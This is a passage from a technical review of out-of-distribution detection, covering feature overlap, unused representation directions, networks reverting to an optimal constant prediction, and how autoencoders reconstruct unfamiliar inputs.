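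The overlap shrank slowly as encoders got larger. The largest model in the study, a version of the self-supervised encoder DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, still had an error above 5% when the unfamiliar images came from new ImageNet-like classes. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but that is true only for linear classifiers, since a curved boundary might separate some of the remaining images.

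Later work suggests that one of the hardest benchmark pairs may involve less overlap than it seems. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and looked for pairs where a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar data separated them almost perfectly, but every detector trained only on familiar data scored below 65%. Of 24 standard pairs, only CIFAR-100 as familiar data with CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar data met both conditions. The density estimate in Pearce and colleagues' study did worst on the same pair. Their ResNet-18 was not pretrained, so it may have lost differences that Balachandran's networks kept, but Balachandran's result shows that detection scores can be very low even with little overlap.

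A mistake in the benchmark can also look like overlap. Balachandran first obtained an AUROC of 32.6% for a document classifier that was supposed to treat memos as unfamiliar. The training data included memos, so the classifier correctly treated them as familiar. After he removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

### Directions that the head ignores

Pearce and colleagues examined only the last hidden layer and scored each vector as a whole. An unfamiliar image might match the training data in the directions that affect the prediction and differ from it in the others.

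Zöngür, Hesse and Roth separated these directions in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (ICCV 2025). A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet represents each image with 2,048 numbers but has only 1,000 classes. At least 1,048 perpendicular directions therefore have no effect on the logits. One further direction raises every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

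Many other directions have only a small effect. To rank them all, Zöngür and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes the head's weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in representation space, and the matching entries of Σ measure how strongly the logits respond to each one. The researchers divided the directions into those with a strong effect and those with little or no effect. They chose the dividing point to make the average length of training vectors as nearly equal as possible in the two groups. They then measured how closely an image's direction within each group matched those of the most similar training images. The table gives the AUROC of this score.

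| Part of the representation | Far OOD | Near OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Directions the head uses | 76.3% | 70.2% |
| Whole representation | 87.8% | 71.8% |
| Directions the head largely ignores | 92.7% | 67.5% |

The far datasets contain textures, wildlife and a broad collection of other images, while the near datasets contain new classes that resemble those in ImageNet. For the far datasets, much of the difference from the training data remained in directions that hardly affect the prediction. The encoder seems to have mapped many of these images onto the training data in the directions the prediction head uses, but not in the others. For the near datasets, the directions that hardly affect the prediction were slightly less useful than the others for telling new images from training images.

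Overlap does not fully explain the low scores for near images. Zöngür and colleagues also applied a different score to the directions the head uses. This score rescales the activations, then combines the resulting logits into a single number called the energy. It raised the near-OOD AUROC from 70.2% to 84.9%, so the directions contained information that the similarity score had missed.

How much the ignored directions help also depends on the network. On another benchmark with four unfamiliar datasets, they gave an average AUROC of 89.9% for the ResNet-50 but 76.2% for MobileNetV2, a smaller network. MobileNetV2's AUROC was 96.4% on textures but 64.8% on photographs of places.

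Researchers give conflicting accounts of what training does to such directions. Zöngür and colleagues argue that the loss does not change when a vector moves in a direction the head ignores, so training leaves the network's behaviour there much as it was with random weights. Random networks can preserve many differences between images. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for training sets from a single domain, such as X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to tell one disease from another, and the paper proves that ideal training discards this information completely:

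I(x_d; z) = 0

Here x_d stands for the features that identify the domain, and I is mutual information, which is zero when the representation z contains no information about them. In that case, any detector that uses only z could mistake a photograph of a cat for a familiar X-ray.

The proof assumes that training follows the information bottleneck principle, under which a network keeps only the information it needs to predict its labels and discards the rest. If real training does not actively remove the other information, some of it may survive by chance. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) predicts that the loss of information will be most severe when the images within each class look alike, because the representation then varies in only about as many directions as there are classes. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so Zöngür and colleagues' results do not rule out a much greater loss in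 a classifier trained only on X-rays.

### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues draw the broader conclusion from these failures that distance-based and softmax-based OOD detectors measure the wrong quantities. They first made this argument in *Position* (2025), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, and extended it in July 2025. An OOD detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distance-based detectors instead measure whether the input's representation is unusual, and softmax-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. These quantities can differ even for a perfectly trained classifier.

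One example is a set of photographs of striped textures. ImageNet classifiers were about as confident about them as about familiar images, so softmax-based scores did little better than guessing at telling the two apart. Across 14 models and several unfamiliar datasets, these scores had an average false positive rate of more than 60%.

They also argue against using a model's uncertainty about its parameters to detect unfamiliar inputs. More training data reduces this uncertainty but does not make unfamiliar inputs less common. In an experiment with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, they estimated this uncertainty for a classifier's last layer. As the training data grew, OOD detection got worse, approaching an ordinary classifier's performance.

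The argument shows that a classifier trained only on known classes is not guaranteed to detect new ones, but detection can still work on some datasets. Using a standard ImageNet classifier, Zöngür and colleagues combined scores from both groups of directions and reached an average AUROC of 97.0% on far datasets and 84.2% on near ones. Such results depend on which features the classifier learned and which unfamiliar images it receives.

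Overlap can also be useful. Li and colleagues point out that designers often want a network to respond the same way to a clean photograph and a noisy one, or to images from different hospitals. If the correct label stays the same, mapping the new image onto familiar ones helps the classifier, even though it makes the change harder to detect.

### Changing the training objective

Most of these experiments used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. In March 2026, Genç and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. Triplet loss brings images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Prototype loss moves each image towards a learned centre for its class, and average precision (AP) loss trains the network to rank members of a class above other images.

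All the networks were ResNet-18s, evaluated on near and far datasets from OpenOOD. The far datasets include images of digits, textures and wildlife. The table gives the AUROC for near and far datasets, in that order, averaged over five runs.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2% / 91.0% | 80.9% / 80.5% | 83.5% / 91.2% |
| Prototype | 87.9% / 91.3% | 80.0% / 79.9% | 80.8% / 89.7% |
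| AP | 88.8% / 92.3% | 79.3% / 77.7% | 82.5% / 90.5% |
| Triplet | 88.9% / 92.3% | 77.0% / 80.5% | 74.4% / 84.7% |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent objective. Triplet loss did well on CIFAR-10 but fell behind on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. There it also classified only 68% of familiar images correctly, compared with about 86–87% for the other objectives. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets are harder to find when there are many classes.

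For every objective, detection was considerably worse when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, as in Pearce and colleagues' study. With cross-entropy and CIFAR-100, the far datasets were no easier to detect than the near ones. The training data therefore made more difference here than the choice among the three objectives with similar accuracy.

Genç and colleagues paired each training objective with a score that suited it, using nearest-neighbour distance for triplet loss and softmax-based scores for the others. A difference in AUROC could therefore come from the encoder, the score or both. They also did not separate errors due to overlap from errors due to extrapolation, so the comparison does not show which objective causes the least overlap.

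## Shrinking features and the return to a default prediction

On image benchmarks, a network is often as confident about an unfamiliar photograph as about a familiar one because their features overlap. In 2023, however, Kang and colleagues compared datasets at increasing distances from the training data and found that a network's predictions moved towards a single constant as the distance grew. This constant was usually close to the optimal constant solution (OCS).

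### The hypothesis and its test

The OCS is the constant prediction c that gives the lowest average loss on the training data:

c* = the c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yₙ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yₙ is the label of example n and L is the loss. The inputs do not appear in the formula, so the default depends only on the labels and the loss.

| Loss | Network's output | OCS |
|---|---|---|
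| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | Each class's share of the training labels |
| Mean squared error | One or more numbers | The average label |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A mean and a standard deviation | The mean and standard deviation of the labels |

If a network estimates age from photographs of faces and its training set has equal numbers of people aged 20, 40 and 60, the third loss gives a default prediction of 40 with a standard deviation of about 16. When the network can use the photograph, it would normally predict a much narrower range.

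Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets: CIFAR-10, 200 classes of ImageNet, product photographs, two collections of living and non-living things, Amazon reviews, skin lesions and faces. The shifted versions included noisy images, sketches, clip art, new subclasses of the same classes, and skin images from patients in other countries. They used ResNet and VGG networks for images and DistilBERT for text.

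The researchers plotted each evaluation dataset as a point. The horizontal axis showed how easily the discriminator could tell that dataset from the training data. The vertical axis showed the average distance between the network's predictions and the OCS. For the mean squared error models, this was the squared difference. For the others, it was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for class probabilities p is

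distance = Σ p log(p / c*)

If the default is 70% dog and 30% cat, a prediction of 97% dog has a distance of 0.25 from it, and a prediction of 75% dog has a distance of 0.006.

Predictions moved closer to the OCS as the discriminator's score rose. The trend was fairly consistent across the three losses, the network types, and both images and text. Networks trained with the Gaussian loss also predicted larger standard deviations on less familiar inputs. If all their outputs had simply shrunk, the predicted standard deviations would have fallen.

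Kang and colleagues note that the comparison is informative only if the datasets contain similar mixtures of labels. The text result is also weaker than the others because, to strengthen the shift, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the OCS.

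### How the signal fades from layer to layer

Kang and colleagues measured two ratios for a representation φ entering a layer with weight matrix W:

alignment = ‖Vᵀφ‖² / ‖φ‖²

signal = (average ‖Wφ‖² for OOD inputs) / (average ‖Wφ‖² for training inputs)

The columns of V are the directions to which W responds most strongly.

Suppose W multiplies the first number of a representation by 2 and the second by 0.1. A familiar input is represented as (3, 1) and an unfamiliar one as (1, 3). The two vectors have the same length, but their alignments with the first direction are 0.9 and 0.1. The layer turns them into (6, 0.1) and (2, 0.3), so the signal ratio is 4.09/36.01, or about 0.11.

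In the proposed mechanism, this loss accumulates over several layers while the biases stay the same for every input, so the biases account for more of the output. The output approaches the value the network would produce with no signal from the input.

Both ratios fell in the later layers as the researchers rotated MNIST digits further or added more noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. The signal loss also grew with depth. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and other artistic renditions. Smaller networks showed them too, whether they used batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. Layer normalisation controls a vector's size but does not correct its direction, so the next weight matrix can still remove most of the signal.

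To test the role of the biases, the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero and ran the rest of the network on the biases alone. The output closely matched the OCS, both for a classifier and for a model trained with squared error.

If the biases of a dog-and-cat classifier encode a 70:30 default in favor of dogs, they raise the dog logit by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, relative to the cat logit.

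| Gap contributed by the input | Total gap | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.85 | 99% |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 78% |
| 0.04 | 0.89 | 71% |

One reason the constants might encode the OCS is that networks learn it first. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, showed by experiment and theory that early in training, a network's outputs match the distribution of labels and ignore the input. This early solution could survive in the biases if later training mainly adds input-dependent signals, but later training can also change the biases.

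### What the proofs establish

Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Its ReLU network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The network therefore has no biases. Training uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the inputs have length at most 1.

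Their Proposition 4.1 gives a minimum length for the representations of familiar inputs. Suppose the network classifies every training example correctly with a margin (the output multiplied by the correct label) of at least γ. If the layers after some point can multiply a vector's length by at most C, each training example's representation at that point must have a length of at least γ/C for the output to reach γ. With enough training data, roughly the same bound holds on average for new inputs from the training distribution.

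Theorem 4.1 concerns unfamiliar inputs. It assumes that a smaller network could already separate the training classes with a margin of 1. Earlier work had shown that gradient flow favours solutions with small weights for a given margin. In a network that is deep and wide enough, each weight matrix of the best such solution is close to rank one, so it responds to almost nothing outside a single direction. The theorem says that if unfamiliar representations have an average component of at most ε along that direction in any one layer, the size of the final output is at most about

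C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) · √((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants.

This bound is weaker than the accompanying explanation suggests. As L grows, its second term approaches 1, so the bound does not guarantee a small output even when ε is zero. An earlier line of the proof contains a tighter expression, with 1 subtracted under the square root, that does approach zero. The theorem also does not prove that unfamiliar inputs miss the important direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that they do, reasoning that training never optimises the network for such inputs.

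By Proposition 4.2, a single bias added to the output is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, which are the training examples the network separates least clearly. With seven margin points labelled +1 and three labelled −1, the sum is 4, so the bias favours the +1 class. The bias approximates the OCS if the margin points have the same class proportions as the full training set. But one class may be overrepresented among the margin points, since they are the hardest examples.

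### Directions that later layers barely use

Poor alignment with later layers can also reduce accuracy. In *Don't forget the nullspace!*, Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that fail on familiar classes in a new domain. They traced one kind of failure to test representations that lie in the nullspace of the learned features, the directions that the features do not respond to. They found this failure in networks trained on rotated digits, wildlife photographs and several collections of images in different styles.

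As a remedy, they projected intermediate representations onto the directions that gave the best training accuracy, which consistently improved accuracy in the new domains. If the next layer had completely ignored the removed directions, removing them would not have changed the result. The improvement therefore suggests that some of them still affected the output and made it less accurate.

A layer-by-layer study found where these unused directions arise. Uematsu, Haruki and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-induced information loss of outliers in deep neural networks*, trained VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured the stable rank of each weight matrix W:

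stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values of W) / (largest squared singular value of W)

A singular value measures how strongly a matrix responds to one of its main directions, and the stable rank roughly counts the directions with large singular values. It is 10 for a matrix that responds equally to ten directions and to no others, and close to 1 for a matrix dominated by one direction. The stable rank rose with depth in the earlier layers, then dropped sharply, usually just after the last pooling layer before the final average. The stable rank of the representations' covariance matrix dropped at almost the same layer.

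Uematsu and colleagues conclude that these narrow weight matrices keep the information needed for familiar classes and discard most of the information about unfamiliar images. They used a version of the alignment ratio as an OOD score for VGG-13 and left out the directions to which the weights respond only weakly. Its AUROC was 90.1% on CIFAR-100, 96.0% on SVHN and 97.8% on MNIST, compared with 88.6%, 94.4% and 92.7% for softmax probability. When they kept the weak directions, the AUROC fell to between 47% and 70%. The important difference is therefore how strongly the weights respond to a representation, since one that produces only a small response can still lie in the full subspace.

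VGG-13 still favored some classes after discarding most of the information in unfamiliar images. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in its ten classes, so the OCS gives each class 10%. But VGG-13's predictions for MNIST digits were about as concentrated as if it had divided the digits equally among only three classes. Uematsu and colleagues attribute this to features shared by the images in a dataset, such as the presence of a digit, which leave a small common signal after most other information is lost.

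Such uneven choices are compatible with a return to the OCS, because when all ten probabilities are close to 10%, a small shared signal can make the same class the most probable every time. Uematsu and colleagues suggest that this signal may also contribute to overconfidence. To do so, it would have to move the probabilities far from 10%, and class counts alone cannot show whether it does.

Uematsu and colleagues also found that the narrowing was weaker and detection was poorer when the training data had many classes. In contrast, *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that the narrowing caused by training on a single domain makes distance-based and logit-based scores less sensitive to domain changes. A narrow set of directions can therefore lead to shrinkage or to projection, depending on whether an unfamiliar input still produces a normal signal along those directions.

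Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tested a related idea in models that predict labels for the rows of a table (*When to Trust a PFN*, November 2026). They briefly retrained a model's output stage to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while still answering correctly on labelled familiar rows. These goals conflict when the batch is familiar, but are easier to meet together when it is far from the training data, because the weight changes they require are then nearly perpendicular.

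The theorem behind this method covers only severe shifts. Nguyen and colleagues checked its condition on ten datasets, and none met it. The measured conflict was still lower for shifted batches on nine of the ten. This supports the idea that shifted inputs use different directions or produce weaker signals, but the experiment did not measure distance to the OCS.

### Missing familiar features

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) offered a similar explanation for how new classes are detected. They proposed that logit-based detectors succeed mainly because a new object lacks features the network has learned, not because the network detects anything new in it.

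In a DenseNet trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, about ten entries of the representation exceeded 1 on average for images from those classes, compared with six for images from the other four. The difference held at every threshold except the very lowest. Other researchers had already found that new classes produce shorter vectors, including in a self-supervised encoder.

To find out whether the missing features belonged to the objects or the backgrounds, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and tested it on seven others. They blurred the object in each familiar image and recorded which entries of the representation changed. They could then use the head's weights to calculate how much each kind of entry lowered a new object's score.

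In the image with the lowest maximum logit, entries that normally respond to the object and support the predicted class accounted for a drop of 6.2 in the logit. Entries that normally fall when the object is present, and count against the class, accounted for a drop of 1.1. The other two groups together accounted for less than 0.2. Across 857 images of new objects, the first group explained nearly all the variation in the score. For the new objects that the detector scored as most familiar, this group contributed more than it did in an average familiar image. Features therefore tend to shrink for new objects, but not for all of them.

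Dietterich and Guyer then tested three predictions:

- The maximum logit should detect new classes better than Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only features relevant to one class. Its AUROC was between 73% and 88% on five benchmarks, while Mahalanobis distance scored between 45% and 63%.
- Hiding a familiar object should make it look new. Blurring the familiar objects reduced the AUROC from 67% to 54%.
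- Training on extra classes should help by adding more specific features. With 80 additional CIFAR-100 classes, the AUROC rose from 76% to 89%.

The first result only weakly supports the hypothesis, because Sun and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance can fail even where nearest-neighbour distance works well. The blurring and extra-class experiments are more informative because they changed the features themselves.

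A detector that relies on missing features will also overlook a new object beside a familiar one, because the familiar object supplies the expected features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes a new category for a very similar training category. The representation probably doesn't shrink much in either case.

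### When predictions move away from the default

Kang, Setlur and colleagues titled an earlier workshop paper *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*, and the published version describes two exceptions.

The first used the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The altered MNIST digits were further from the training distribution than ordinary digits, but the predictions for them were further from the OCS, and their representations were longer at every measured layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the representations more closely with the weights, reversing the usual loss of alignment.

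The second exception arose without an attacker, in a network that estimated age from faces. Its predictions moved towards its default as the images became blurrier. When the researchers instead added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the predictions moved further from the default, towards higher ages, and the network's representations grew longer. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, it was extrapolating a learned trend, since blur removed that texture and noise added more of it.

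The direction of a shift therefore matters as much as its size. A corruption that removes the features a network uses should weaken the signal, while one that exaggerates them can strengthen it. Kang and colleagues do not claim they can predict which shifts will lead to the OCS.

### A default is neither a match nor a continued trend

Suppose a classifier whose default prediction is 70% dog and 30% cat receives 100 unfamiliar images. Under projection, it might classify 70 as dogs and 30 as cats, each with about 97% confidence. The average prediction would be close to the OCS, although no single image received the default. Under shrinkage, each image would get roughly 70% dog and 30% cat. Kang and colleagues calculated the distance to the OCS for each input before averaging, so their main result cannot come from confident predictions that average out to the OCS.

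The representations also differ, because shrinkage may move a vector towards a point far from every training cluster. In a plot of the DenseNet's representations, Dietterich and Guyer found the new classes mostly in the centre, with the six familiar classes arranged around it.

When a network extrapolates, larger changes to the input produce larger outputs, whereas a network returning to its default responds less and less to further changes. Rocha and colleagues (2026) found a small example of a return to the default among 15 GELU networks trained on x². The outputs of 14 networks grew without limit in both directions. In the other network, every hidden unit had a positive input weight, so all the units switched off for large negative inputs and the output returned to the final bias.

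Rocha and colleagues accept Kang and colleagues' result as an exception to their account of networks that diverge outside the training range. They limit that account to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They give three reasons for the different behaviour: softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, normalisation limits activations, and only the biases tend to affect the output when inputs are distant and high-dimensional.

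The limit on the output is not a sufficient explanation on its own. Hein and colleagues proved that when inputs are scaled without limit, probabilities can approach certainty instead of the class shares. Kang and colleagues also observed the return to the OCS with the Gaussian loss, whose predicted mean is not confined to a fixed range. The loss of signal from the input explains more of the evidence.

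Rocha and colleagues point out that a default can be more dangerous than a diverging prediction, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middle value. An age estimate of 40 looks reasonable even if the network has stopped using the photograph, while an estimate of 400 is obviously wrong. Training with the Gaussian loss reduces this problem because the network outputs a wide standard deviation along with the 40, whereas a network trained with squared error outputs only the 40.

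### Larger singular values in unfamiliar images

One finding seems to contradict the idea that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker representations. Song, Sebe and Wang (2022), in *RankFeat*, examined the feature map of each image before the network averages it over positions. This map is a matrix X with one row for each feature and one column for each position in the image. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple patterns:

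X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, u is a combination of features, v is its distribution over the image and s is its strength. In an ImageNet classifier, the largest strength, s₁, tended to be much larger for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, while the others were similar for both.

The strongest pattern accounted for 29% of the total squared strength in ImageNet images and 35% to 42% in four unfamiliar datasets. Training caused this difference, since a network with random weights showed almost none.

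*RankFeat* removes the strongest pattern and calculates the logits from the rest of the matrix. Removing the pattern changed the predicted class for most unfamiliar images but for relatively few familiar ones. Song and colleagues used these logits as an OOD score and combined two layers, which gave an average false positive rate of 36.8%, compared with 54.7% for the best earlier method they tested.

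Uematsu and colleagues argue that their account explains this result, because an unfamiliar image that keeps little beyond the signal common to its dataset will have most of its strength in one pattern. That explains why the strongest pattern has a larger share, but not why it is larger in absolute terms. If the remaining singular values are the same, shares of 35% to 42% instead of 29% imply that the unfamiliar feature maps have about 10% to 24% more total squared strength, so they have not shrunk at this stage of the network.

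Both findings can still be true, because Kang and colleagues measured the signal after multiplication by the next layer's weights, which can shrink even a large pattern. Averaging over positions can also weaken a pattern, especially a concentrated one. On a map with 49 positions, a pattern of strength s₁ adds s₁/7 to the length of the averaged vector if it is spread evenly, but only s₁/49 if it is confined to one position. Even a weak signal can decide the predicted class when the rest of the representation contributes less, which would explain why removing the strongest pattern changes so many predictions.

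This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither group measured both quantities on the same images. The groups also studied different shifts, with Kang and colleagues mostly using altered versions of known classes and Song and colleagues using new classes. Some conflict may remain even after averaging. Song and colleagues describe an earlier method, ReAct, based on the observation that unfamiliar images can trigger unusually high values in the last hidden layer, whereas Dietterich and Guyer found fewer high values there. The layer could have fewer active entries and still have a few extreme ones, but the difference could also mean that only some networks and datasets produce shrinkage.

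### Choosing what the network returns to

Because the OCS depends on the labels and the loss, a designer can choose a task whose default prediction is cautious. Kang and colleagues showed this with a system that could either classify a CIFAR-10 image or abstain. A correct answer scored +1, a wrong answer −4 and abstention 0.

They trained one network to predict the reward for each possible action, using squared error. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always choosing a particular class is

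0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The average reward for abstaining is 0, so if a strange image moves every prediction towards its average, abstention has the highest predicted reward. As the researchers added noise to photographs of cars, the predicted rewards for the other options approached −3.5 and the system abstained more often.

An ordinary classifier behaves differently under the same shift. Its default is a probability of 10% for each class, and no training image has abstention as its correct label. A system that picks the most probable class will therefore choose one of the ten even when it has almost no information.

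On CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, both systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward model's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Its results were much closer to those of an oracle calibrated on the shifted data than to the ordinary classifier's.

The advantage comes largely from the decision rule. Choosing a class with probability p has an expected reward of p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 80%. An ordinary classifier with an 80% threshold would also abstain if its probabilities returned to 10%. The oracle used such a threshold. Kang and colleagues present their method as a demonstration and say it is probably no better than the best existing methods.

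The cautious default also depends on the penalties. With ten classes and a penalty of 0.05 for a wrong answer, the average reward for choosing a class is 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055. If the reward model returned to its OCS, the system would then guess, because guessing has a slightly higher average reward than abstaining. With either penalty, an unfamiliar image that overlaps a training class can get a predicted reward close to +1, and the system will then classify it confidently.

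## Autoencoders that reconstruct unfamiliar inputs as familiar ones

An autoencoder's output is the same kind of object as its input, so a researcher can see how it reconstructs an unfamiliar image. If the encoder maps an input x to a latent vector z = E(x), and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction D(z), the reconstruction error is ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits sometimes reconstructs an image of random pixels as a digit. The decoder may be responsible for this, so the reconstruction alone doesn't show that the encoder maps unfamiliar inputs onto its training data.

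### The nearest point on the decoder's surface

As z runs through all its possible values, the decoder's outputs form a surface in the space of inputs. With one latent number the surface is a curve, and with two it is a sheet. Hauschultz, Palm and colleagues (2022), in *Is an encoder within reach?*, point out that for a given decoder, the best possible encoder is

E*(x) = the z that minimises ‖x − D(z)‖²

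D(E*(x)) is therefore the projection of x onto the surface, meaning the point on the surface nearest to x, and the reconstruction error is the squared distance between the two. Ordinary training trains the encoder to find this point only for training inputs, so the encoder may fail to find it for others.

Some inputs have several nearest points. If the surface is a circle, for example, the centre is equally far from every point on it. The reach of a surface is the largest distance within which every input has exactly one nearest point. For a circle, it equals the radius. Because one tight bend can make the reach of a whole surface small, Hauschultz and colleagues defined a local version for each point p:

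r(p) = the smallest value of ‖q − p‖² / (2‖N(q − p)‖) over the other points q on the surface

Here N keeps only the part of q − p perpendicular to the surface at p. On a circle of radius R, the ratio is R for every q.

The researchers trained an autoencoder with 128 latent numbers on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. For almost all the validation images, the distance to the reconstruction was greater than the estimated local reach. These images may still have a single nearest point, but the theory does not guarantee it. The estimate checks only some of the points q, so it can only be too large, and sampling error cannot explain the result. Since almost all of these familiar faces lack the guarantee, the latent vector of a less familiar image may be an arbitrary choice among equally good ones.

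### Across the line and along it

A linear autoencoder with two-number inputs shows how projection and extrapolation can occur together. Suppose the training data fill the segment from (−5, 0) to (5, 0). The encoder keeps only the first coordinate, and the decoder puts a zero after it:

E(a, b) = a and D(z) = (z, 0)

The table gives the error as an ordinary distance, without squaring it.

| Input | Latent number | Reconstruction | Error | Distance to training data |
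|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 3 | (3, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (300, 4) | 300 | (300, 0) | 4 | 295 |
| (300, 0) | 300 | (300, 0) | 0 | 295 |

The autoencoder projects inputs that lie off the data line onto it, but extrapolates without limit along the line. It gives (3, 4) the same latent number as a training point, so only the reconstruction error shows that the input is unfamiliar. It reconstructs (300, 0) with no error, so that input can be identified as unfamiliar only by its unusual latent number.

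Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that every optimally trained linear autoencoder has this weakness. Such a network keeps the main directions of variation in the training data, as PCA does. If these perpendicular directions, each of length one, are the columns of a matrix V, and the data are centred on zero, the reconstruction of x is VVᵀx. Any input of the form x = Vc comes back unchanged, because VᵀV is the identity matrix:

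VVᵀ(Vc) = V(VᵀV)c = Vc

The vector c can have any length, so an input can be arbitrarily far from all the training data and still have zero error.

Bouman and Heskes then trained small nonlinear autoencoders on artificial two-dimensional data. Those with ReLU units reconstructed some areas well outside the data almost perfectly, as expected of a network whose outermost pieces are linear. These areas did not always continue indefinitely, because the outermost pieces of the encoder and decoder did not match exactly. An autoencoder with sigmoid units, which level off, reconstructed points poorly beyond the ends of a single cluster. When the data formed two clusters, it also had low errors in a band between them.

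### Applying the autoencoder twice

A projection leaves every point on its surface where it is, so applying it a second time changes nothing:

P(P(x)) = P(x)

An autoencoder is idempotent if passing its output through it again leaves that output unchanged. The linear autoencoder is idempotent because it maps (3, 4) to (3, 0) and (3, 0) to itself. *Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation* (Alharthi, Aldarmaki and colleagues, 2026) uses idempotence to test whether an autoencoder acts as a projection.

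A map that sends every input to the nearest point in a set must be idempotent, but not every idempotent map does this. For example, the map that sends (a, b) to (a + b, 0) is idempotent, but it moves (3, 4) to (7, 0) instead of to (3, 0), the nearest point on the horizontal axis.

Alharthi and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoders fail the test. On six artificial surfaces in three dimensions, the arrangement of the points collapsed after ten rounds of encoding and decoding. To reduce this drift, the researchers added a loss,

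‖E(D(z)) − z‖², with z = E(x)

which penalises any change in the latent vector when the encoder processes the reconstruction. If the loss is zero for an input, the second reconstruction is identical to the first.

They trained VQ-VAE-2, an image autoencoder, on CelebA and ran it for 30 rounds on LFW, another collection of face photographs. On average over the rounds, the new loss lowered the mean squared error from 0.0073 to 0.0038, and the error varied much less between rounds. But LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, worsened from 0.105 to 0.125. The LFW photographs are also only mildly unfamiliar to a network trained on faces.

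### Random pixels that came back as digits

Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, used much stranger inputs. They trained autoencoders on MNIST with latent sizes from 2 to 19, keeping the other layers identical and using two random seeds. They then created ten datasets of 70,000 images by drawing every pixel at random from different probability distributions. The datasets' average brightness ranged from 0.13, the same as in MNIST, to 0.87.

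The reconstructions depended on the latent size:

- At the smallest sizes, random images came back looking like MNIST digits. Which digit appeared varied within a dataset, between datasets and between seeds.
- At moderate sizes, the reconstructions still looked like digits but no longer differed between datasets.
- At larger sizes, each autoencoder turned random images into much the same "generalized character", a pen-like shape that was not a digit. The shape changed with the latent size and the seed.

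Agarwala and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder with very few latent dimensions is too constrained to output anything except digits. In that case, a digit-like output is little evidence of where the encoder mapped the input.

To learn more about the latent vectors, Agarwala and colleagues calculated Jacobians of the map E(D(z)), which decodes a latent vector and encodes the result. The Jacobian of a map at a point is a matrix that describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular directions, though complex eigenvalues indicate rotation. For MNIST digits, the average eigenvalue was close to 1, as one would expect if the map leaves their latent vectors almost unchanged. For many of the random datasets, the average was quite different from 1, even when the reconstructions looked like digits.

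The researchers argue that nearby latent vectors should have similar Jacobians and therefore similar eigenvalues. They conclude that the random images' latent vectors were far from those of digits, so the decoder was responsible for much of the apparent projection.

This can happen in the linear example if the decoder replaces any latent number above 5 with 5. The input (300, 4) still has the latent number 300, far outside the training range, but its reconstruction is now (5, 0), a training point. The encoder has extrapolated, and the decoder has mapped the result back to the training data. The reconstruction error is about 295, so a detector that uses it would flag this input. In the MNIST study too, errors were small only for the digits.

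The eigenvalue argument is only suggestive, because Agarwala and colleagues did not measure latent distances directly. The Jacobian of a ReLU network can jump when a unit switches on or off, so its eigenvalues can differ between two neighbouring latent vectors. Eigenvalues can also change a lot when a matrix changes slightly. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has two eigenvalues of 0, but changing its bottom-left entry to 0.0001 moves them to 0.01 and −0.01, a hundred times the size of the change.

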